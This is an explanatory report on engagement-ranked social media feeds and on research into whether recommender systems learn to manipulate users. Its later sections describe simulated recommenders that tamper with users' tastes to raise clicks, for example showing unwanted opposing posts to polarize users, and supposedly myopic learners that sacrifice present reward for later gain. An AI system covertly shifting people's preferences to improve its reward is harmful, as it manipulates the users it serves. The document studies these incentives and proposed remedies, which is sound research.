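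Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Replies went to posts that matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm treats the argument as interest and shows them more posts like it. Since X weights replies so heavily, changing the weights might help a good deal. But the evidence on users' own engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the explanation experimentally.

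### Asking users instead

Platforms can instead ask people what they thought of an item and rank by their answers. YouTube does some of this. It asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings viewers didn't give. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about individual items in some way, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive" in recommenders generally.

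Surveys have shown how poor the older signals can be. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. The survey showed that Meta's previous rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the interests they identified were not true interests.

The main difficulty with satisfaction surveys is that few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese company Kuaishou for a short-video platform. The platform asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click on under 2% of those requests, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A model trained on answers and behavior together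 would learn almost entirely from behavior. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters that training on behavioral data could not change. They then trained the main model to favor videos that satisfied people over videos that didn't.

They tested the changed objective for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's traffic, in two parts of the service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The change therefore slightly improved what users reported without reducing engagement. A week is too short to tell whether these gains last, as YouTube's experience with tabloid videos shows.

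Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook's internal tests showed larger effects on particular kinds of content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3%.

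A survey answer is still a proxy, and a company has to choose the question. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" hardly separates good posts from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. Predictions of people's answers are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Satisfaction can also be a bad guide. YouTube points out that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it demotes those videos anyway.

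Longer conversations might get better answers about what people want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people and built a feed to match what they said. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, with no preference in the rest. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, they preferred the new feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

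### Experiments that change the ranking from outside

Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Independent tests are getting harder because platforms are cooperating less with researchers and sharing less data, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes. Some researchers get around this with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it.

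In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest such experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feed rankings with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, all aimed at social goals. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

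With the new rankings, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking evidently did not maximize these participants' desktop use. Participants with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of two rankings, the one that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes, so an objective that is better for society may not be the one that users enjoy most.

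Turning off an engagement ranking may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had one.

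The gap between engagement and what people say they want is well measured, but researchers still dispute whether engagement ranking polarizes people or harms their mental health. On polarization, Stray and colleagues' new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a reduction of about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree warmth scale, though this doesn't prove that the usual ranking had caused the hostility. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility from switching X's algorithm on or off, and earlier experiments with Meta found none from changes to Facebook and Instagram. On mental health, Stray and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oldemburgo de Mello and others that linked Twitter use to short-term drops in well-being, but it tracked people's ordinary use instead of assigning it at random. Neither Stray's nor Gauthier's randomized experiment found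 an effect on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move these broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect. The experiments also change only some users' feeds, so they can't measure what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone and creators began to post different things.

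## Can a system that only predicts clicks end up changing its users?

When X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, it changed the behavior it would later have to predict. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that click-maximizing feeds change people because this gets more clicks than showing them what they already like. If an algorithm can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", Russell says, it can then show them items they are likely to click. He thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

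According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". His claim is about what training selects for, and it requires four things: feeds can change people, those changes raise later clicks, the training process can detect the connection, and the system actually learns to exploit it.

### Can feeds change people?

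Engagement recommenders can change their users, at least somewhat. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political views on X, though they detected no effect on which party people identified with. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days to show them more or less partisan hostility and antidemocratic sentiment (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). This affected how participants felt about their political opponents, and seeing more of this content immediately made people sadder and angrier. By contrast, Liu, Hu and colleagues found that brief exposure to one-sided recommendations on YouTube had little effect (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

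None of this shows that people became easier to predict, which is the change Russell's argument depends on. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, an online discussion of Russell's claim, zdgroff (2021) suggests a more direct test. Researchers would give one group a recommender and withhold it from another, then put both groups in the same environment and check whether the first group had become more predictable.

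A feed might also make people more predictable by accident. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm learns that a user prefers one item and recommends it more often. If it does this aggressively, the user comes to prefer fewer and fewer items. The paper cites a 2014 study in which film recommendations also narrowed over time, although people who followed them had a positive experience. Narrower tastes are generally easier to predict, so a feed could produce the outcome Russell describes without any incentive to do so.

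### Does changing people pay?

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that influences its own target. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, divide the error a model makes in use into two parts:

error in use = error on today's users + change in error as users respond to the model

A firm can reduce the first part by *learning*, or fitting its existing data better, and the second by *steering*, or moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a blunt way to steer, in which a platform predicts what a user will do next month and then spends the month pushing the user toward it.

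Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on what steering can gain. They compare the model that fits past data best with the model that would have the lowest error once its own effects on users are included:

extra error from learning alone ≤ 4LP

Here P is the firm's *performative power*, the largest average change in users' data that any model available to the firm could cause. L is the most the error can change per unit of change in the data. If the firm can barely change its users' data, P is close to zero and the firm can gain little from steering. A large P doesn't guarantee that steering will benefit the firm, because the formula gives only the maximum possible gain.

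Routine retraining differs from steering because it adapts a model to users as they change, without searching for the change that would most reduce the model's error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) showed that, under certain conditions, a firm that keeps retraining on new data reaches a stable point, where its model fits the behavior that the model itself causes. But Hardt and colleagues point out that a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest error.

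Making users more predictable can also conflict with a feed's purpose of getting clicks. If someone clicks on a post with probability p, the best possible prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 when p is 5%, 0.0099 when p is 1%, and zero when the person never clicks. Since engagement rates are so low, a system rewarded only for accuracy could increase its reward by making people click less.

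A system that ranks by expected clicks gains only if people click more on what it shows them, which can happen when their tastes are concentrated. Suppose one user has a 1% chance of clicking on a post about any of ten topics, while another has a 10% chance of clicking on a post about one topic and ignores the other nine. These chances add up to the same total for both users, but a feed tailored to each user's tastes can get ten times as many clicks from the second. Russell's argument makes the most sense for changes like a shift from the first user's tastes to the second's, which make people both more predictable and more likely to click.

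### Would noise hide the benefit?

zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubts that today's feeds do it for that reason. Changing behavior is hard, so noise would swamp any gain in predictability, and so would the gain from serving people's present tastes. A single video is unlikely to change anyone much. To have an effect, a feed would probably have to recommend similar videos many times, and the clicks on those videos should affect its training far more than any later change in the viewer.

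The low engagement rates in Narayanan's guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute support the point about noise. If feeds have been making their users predictable, those users are still far from predictable. But Narayanan also says that recommenders work well in the aggregate, which counts against this objection.

Pooling data from many users can reveal effects too small to detect in one person's data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that seeing a certain kind of post raises the chance of clicking on each later post from 1% to 1.01%. To detect this reliably, a standard statistical test needs about 16 million later views from each of two groups, one that saw the first post and one that didn't. At 100 posts a day, one person would take more than 400 years to provide the views for one group, while a million people would take about four hours. Real data would require more views because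 one person's clicks are not independent of one another, but a large platform has plenty.

Noise alone therefore wouldn't stop a large platform from finding small effects on its users. But finding them requires comparing the two groups over a long enough period, which a model trained to predict each click separately doesn't do.

A more serious problem for Russell's explanation, raised by a commenter called reallyeli in the same discussion, is that extreme political content may get more clicks right away because it suits users' present tastes. A feed that shows it for this reason could make people more extreme even though its training never rewarded changing their views, and they might then click on even more of it.

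To separate the two explanations, reallyeli asks whether training would produce a feed with less extreme content if such content did not make people more predictable, and guesses that it would not. Another suggestion is to offer the algorithm one item that people are likely to click and another that fewer people will click but that polarizes those who do. Choosing the second would be evidence for Russell's explanation if the polarized users later clicked more, but reallyeli isn't sure that such a pair of items exists in practice.

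Another commenter, nora, defends Russell by arguing that preferences are probably malleable and that recommenders are probably powerful enough to detect this. But even a powerful learner can miss a long-term benefit if its training never gives it credit for one.

### When an incentive is hidden

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners exploit the benefits of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A feed can cause this shift by changing what its users are interested in, or by changing who its users are, since people who dislike what they see may leave. If the people who leave are the hard ones to predict, the feed's accuracy improves even though nobody's interests have changed.

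The shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers about collisions changes its own future inputs by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often run together when they say a system "has an incentive":

- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
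- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a feed has an incentive to drive away those who are harder to predict. This incentive may be hidden from a myopic learner, whose training doesn't account for who comes back tomorrow. A learner with a longer horizon might still not act on it, perhaps because it fails to learn which recommendations drive people away or because it gains more by improving its predictions.

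Hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behavior, which can still happen by accident.

### Paying now for an easier target later

If a learner doesn't exploit an incentive, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the task may just be too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive once it is revealed. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

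In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ depends on a hidden state of the environment, and is σ² in the hard state and zero in the easy state. If the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for y₂, the next step will be in the easy state. Otherwise it will be in the hard state.

The learner's error is the squared difference between its predictions and the actual numbers. If it predicts 0 for y₁ and c for y₂, the expected total is

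expected error = 1 + c² + σ² in the hard state

expected error = 1 + c² in the easy state

On any single step, the best prediction for both numbers is 0. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the error now but reduces the error on the next step by σ². Over many steps, this lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, always predicting 0 for both numbers gives an average error of 2 per step, while always predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ gives about 1.25.

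Training a myopic learner does not reward this trade. The state is already fixed when the learner makes its prediction, so c only adds c² to the current error. Training pushes c toward zero because the saving on the next step is not counted. Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training passed the test.

They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything those learners have learned, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This selection is an outer loop around the inner loop of ordinary training. The inner learners were still myopic and still trained to minimize prediction error.

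When the population was large, learners trained this way often failed the test by giving worse predictions for y₂ that made y₁ easier to predict. With so many learners, a few are likely to predict above 0.5 by chance. These few end up in the easy state and make smaller errors, so the outer loop copies them, even though the inner training keeps pushing their predictions back toward zero.

### A game against one's past self

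The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its last move and its current one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so they should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because a supposedly myopic learner is giving up reward now to get more later.

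Learners passed again under ordinary training but often failed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and failures were more common in larger populations and with more frequent selection. Learners cooperated even when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward, which apparently gave the outer loop no longer a horizon than the learners had.

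Their explanation is that a learner cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is benefiting from its own past cooperation. Selection therefore favors habitual cooperators, although cooperating lowers the reward in any given round.

Two further experiments separated this effect from the effect of a longer horizon. In one, the outer loop used a different algorithm that maximized total reward over an interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. A long-horizon outer loop can therefore also make myopic learners behave as if they were optimizing for future reward.

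The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, which in this case kept an average of the rewards that followed each action. Although the discount factor was zero, the learner still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Cooperation looked better than it was because the learner usually repeated itself, so its average for cooperating came mainly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its average for defecting came mainly from rounds after it had defected.

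The Q-learning result depends on a specific starting setup. Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row and start the game as if its last move had been cooperative. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted with this setup even in runs of 50,000 steps, so setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that a learner will behave myopically.

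Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

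### A feed with drift built in

For a case closer to Russell's, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, most likely from one of the more loyal types. A small neural network chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The network is trained to predict these clicks.

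The top article then affects the user's type in two ways. The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the article, so users who see things they like become more likely to return. Its interest in that kind of article also rises relative to its other interests, which is meant to reflect the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

Under these rules, any recommender in the simulation will change its users. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built the drift into the environment and were testing whether selection would increase it. They ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate learners every ten steps.

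With selection, the recommenders became accurate faster, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. A single type of user typically came to dominate after a few hundred steps.

A recommender might cause more drift simply because it predicts more accurately, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection produced less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They infer that only fairly strong predictors could take advantage of the incentive.

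Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues believe the method is unsuitable for this environment because the copies diverge as their users change, so what works in one copy may not work in another. This would also be a problem on real platforms, since the method relies on interchangeable groups of users and a feed that changes people can make the groups less alike.

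We can't infer from the simulation how much real feeds change people. Its results appeared only when the mix of users was roughly even at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests, which in the main runs was ten times as fast. Every simulated user also clicked on something, so the recommender could not become more accurate by making people stop clicking.

The unit tests provide clearer evidence about incentives, because ordinary training passed both and adding an outer loop was enough to change the result. The outer loop selected the best performers, which produced learners that gave up immediate reward for later reward, even though each learner's own training rewarded only immediate results. A feed that only predicts clicks could similarly come to exploit its effects on users if a company repeatedly tests versions of it and keeps those with the best metrics. Reinforcement learning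 with a long horizon would reward the feed for those effects directly.

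## Does reinforcement learning give a recommender a reason to manipulate?

Suppose a user clicks on half of the items in a feed if the feed leaves their tastes alone. The feed can also push partisan items. The user has only a 0.3 chance of clicking on the first of these, but seeing it changes their tastes, and the chance rises to 0.7 for every later one. If γ is the discount factor, the expected totals are

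leave alone = 0.5/(1 − γ)

push = 0.3 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Leave alone | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 69.6 |

Pushing is the best policy exactly when γ is above 0.5. The user, the items and the proxy are the same in every row, so whether the best policy makes the user more partisan depends only on the horizon.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the system controls whether a user switches permanently from one set of tastes to another. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than is possible without it, every optimal policy causes the switch, provided the horizon is long enough.

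But a longer horizon also makes a learner account for later losses that a myopic one ignores. If pushing drives away 1% of users after every item, the total from pushing at γ = 0.99 falls from 69.6 to 34.8, and leaving users alone is better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but erodes users' trust in the feed. A myopic recommender always shows it, while one with a longer horizon learns not to. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

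### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Researchers use *causal influence diagrams* to look for such incentives without working out the best policy. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing affects another. If a path of arrows runs from a decision through some variable to a reward, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over that variable. In the example above, the path runs from the partisan item through the user's tastes to later clicks.

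*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies this method to feeds. Its example is two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests in addition to the system's records. One arrow runs from earlier recommendations to this variable, because what people read can change what interests them, and another runs from the variable to later clicks. Together, these arrows form a path from recommendations through interests to reward.

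Kasirzadeh and Evans use this path to define *user tampering*, in which a recommender changes users' opinions or tastes because this raises later engagement. They separate two claims:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden interests in a way that raises its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations couldn't change interests.

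If the user's tastes were fixed, the partisan items in the opening example would earn 0.3 every time, and a learner with a γ of 0.9 would not push them. When tastes can change, the same learner does push them, so it is exploiting its ability to tamper with the user's tastes.

Krueger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an incentive that is present and one that a learner pursues. The second definition is more useful for judging a real feed, because almost any feed that affects people's interests will have a path like this in its diagram.

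Shortening the training horizon removes the incentive to influence users for the sake of later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that a learner trained on one step at a time has no control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. Their result doesn't cover an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and they stress that it leaves the incentive for bad single actions in place. For example, a recommender would still be rewarded for showing a misleading headline that gets an immediate click.

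Researchers had already proposed ways to stop a system from tampering with its own reward function, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these won't work for feeds. A feed's reward function stays the same, while the user, who is part of the system's environment, changes. Several proposals also assume that the hidden variable doesn't affect what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns about people's interests from their clicks.

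### Thirty political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper by simulating a feed that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns 1 point per click. The recommender trains on five users, who range from strong left to strong right. The strong left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one.

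The feed can change users through one rule. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the rule multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The reverse applies to right-wing users, and the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, though they acknowledge that the rule greatly simplifies this research.

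The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Its inputs included how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on, but not the user's politics. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, even though left-wing users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half showing left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist posts that matched their existing tastes. It used the same strategy with four users who were not part of its training.

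Showing a user opposing posts first can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing post raises the strong left user's interest in left-wing posts by 10%, an invented figure. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because seven are enough to raise the user's interest to the 75% maximum. In a session of eight posts or fewer, showing any number of right-wing posts first would not increase the average number of clicks.

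The simulation makes tampering easy, because tampering's effects are permanent and users never get annoyed and leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because the neural-network versions used in industry might have missed a tampering policy even if it was the best one. So their experiment is good evidence that an ordinary learner will find and use a way to change people that increases its reward, if one exists, but it can't show whether one exists for real users.

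Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with whichever has drawn the most clicks per post. The alternative earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering even though a policy that didn't aim to tamper did about as well. However, about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarizes users by accident, and some of its reward may come from that.

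### Forecasting what a new feed would do

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their own rule for how users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead tried to learn the rule from platforms' existing records of what users saw and chose. They wanted to predict how a new recommender would change users before anyone deployed it.

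They trained a transformer to predict each user's next choice. It first estimates the user's current tastes, then converts them into a prediction using an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. To predict well, it has to learn how tastes change over time. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers had that recommender pick items for a simulated user, used the transformer to predict the user's choice, added that choice to the user's history and repeated the process.

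Nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle, and an item is more engaging the closer it is to the user's taste. Users begin near 130° and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are less random around 80° and least random around 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users near 270°.

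After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the model estimated tastes almost as well as a method given the true rules. It also correctly predicted that users would mostly drift toward 80° under random recommendations, although it had no data from a purely random recommender.

Carroll and colleagues then trained a myopic recommender (γ = 0) and a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99). The long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them near 270°. The myopic one shifted them in the same direction, but much less.

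To discourage this, they defined "safe shifts", changes in taste that they trusted not to be especially harmful. The two safe shifts were no change and the change that would occur with random recommendations, which they called the natural shift. They trained recommenders on an equally weighted sum of three scores. The first was ordinary engagement. The other two measured how engaging the user's chosen items would have been to someone with the user's original tastes, and to someone whose tastes had shifted naturally.

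| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by naturally shifted tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that would not have engaged the users as they originally were. The penalty largely fixed this. It also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that cares mainly about engagement would have little reason to accept that loss.

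These figures come from training and testing with the true rules for how users change. When the researchers used the learned model instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the manipulative one's score was too high. Judged by users' naturally shifted tastes, its estimated score was 2.05, while its true score was −1.09. A platform relying on such a model might therefore identify the worse of two feeds but underestimate how bad it is.

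Carroll and colleagues also say that they designed the setting so that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will be like this.

### Removing the incentive

A penalty discourages changes in users' tastes, whatever causes them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes training a system so that it gains nothing from such changes.

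Their method first separates out the *delicate* part of the environment, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designers then estimate how this part would have developed under some default behavior, such as random recommendations. They score each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed that way. The system still gets credit for the other effects of its actions, but not for rewards that come from changing the delicate part.

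In the opening example, a system trained this way would compare pushing the user with leaving them alone as if their tastes stayed the same. In that comparison, pushing would lose 0.2 clicks now and gain nothing later, so the system would leave the user alone whatever its discount factor. If the user became partisan for some other reason, the system would start showing partisan items.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this flexibility with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushes the person into a river. An agent trained with their method takes the long way round, but if the person happens to fall in, it takes the short path.

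They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, applying it to the outer loop that picked the best recommenders. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fine for a feed to win loyalty by serving people well. Interests drifted more slowly, and accuracy barely fell. Some drift remained because it is built into the simulation, where even random recommendations caused some.

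The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. If the first partisan item in the opening example earned 0.6 clicks instead of 0.3, showing it would immediately earn more clicks than leaving the user alone. Both a myopic learner and one trained with the path-specific method would then push partisan items. The user's tastes would change just as much, even though neither system would have an incentive to change them.

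The method is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs an estimate of what the user's tastes would be if the feed had not influenced them. A platform has too few clicks from any one person to work this out, so it has to pool data from many users, most of whom the feed has already influenced. It could learn from only the first item each person sees, but it would then have to discard nearly all its data. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions.

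Freezing a model of the user's original tastes would serve people badly, as Kasirzadeh and Evans note, although it would be simpler. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

### Which version of the user counts?

These remedies all judge a feed by tastes the user might have had, so someone has to choose which tastes to use. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users' tastes can change, and find problems with all of them.

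Reinforcement learning recommenders are roughly rewarded for satisfying people's tastes at each moment, which can reward them for making those tastes easier to satisfy. Rewarding a system for satisfying people's original tastes can lock those tastes in, and still leaves an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original wishes would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there. Rewarding a system for satisfying the tastes people would have developed without it means giving up on helping them change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

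The most cautious option they consider allows a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out manipulation that even one version of the user would object to, but in some of their examples doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, adds that the idea of a natural shift contains a value judgment. People might become more polarized without a recommender, and it isn't clear what "without a recommender" means. It could mean random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app. A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would let a system change people's preferences but limit both the size of each change and the total over time. It also measures these changes against a baseline that somebody has to choose.

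### Does manipulation require intent?

The Q-learning recommender gave left-wing users right-wing posts they didn't want and profited from the result. If a person did this, we'd call it manipulation, but the word normally implies intent. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that a definition of manipulation might include:

- *Incentive*: training rewards the system for influencing people.
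- *Intent*: the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior will affect some objective.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off.

They think covertness is probably necessary. If people know about the influence and agree to it, it is persuasion, and if they know but don't agree, it is coercion. They are less sure about intent. Without it, a definition could include accidents, such as a system doing something covert and harmful once while trying random actions. But there is no agreed way to measure intent in software, so a definition that requires it would be hard to apply. The law also differs by country, since market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

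Some researchers have tried to define intent without reference to consciousness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops one formal account, and its examples include a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content to increase watch time. Carroll and colleagues discuss another approach, in which the test is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The Q-learning recommender seems to meet this test, since it showed opposing posts to users whom they would polarize but not to the centrist, whom it couldn't change. This behavior is more systematic than an accident, even though the software only looks up which action has produced the most reward in similar situations.

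A feed that radicalizes people only as a side effect of serving their present tastes isn't manipulating them by most definitions, but it could do the same damage. This distinction therefore matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm. Shortening the planning horizon or using a path-specific objective can deal with a learned strategy of manipulation, but a side effect calls for a better proxy or limits on what the feed may show.

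Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation by a live recommender would be hard to prove, partly because a company that found evidence against itself would have good reason not to publish it. They suggest asking people directly, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. The feed could influence their answers too, but researchers would not have to decide which changes are good.

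### From simulated users to real ones

Newer simulators have more realistic users. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) is part of a growing line of research in which language models play the users, writing posts and reacting to one another's. The simulated users' opinions don't have to follow a single hand-written rule like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, but they may not change as people's do.

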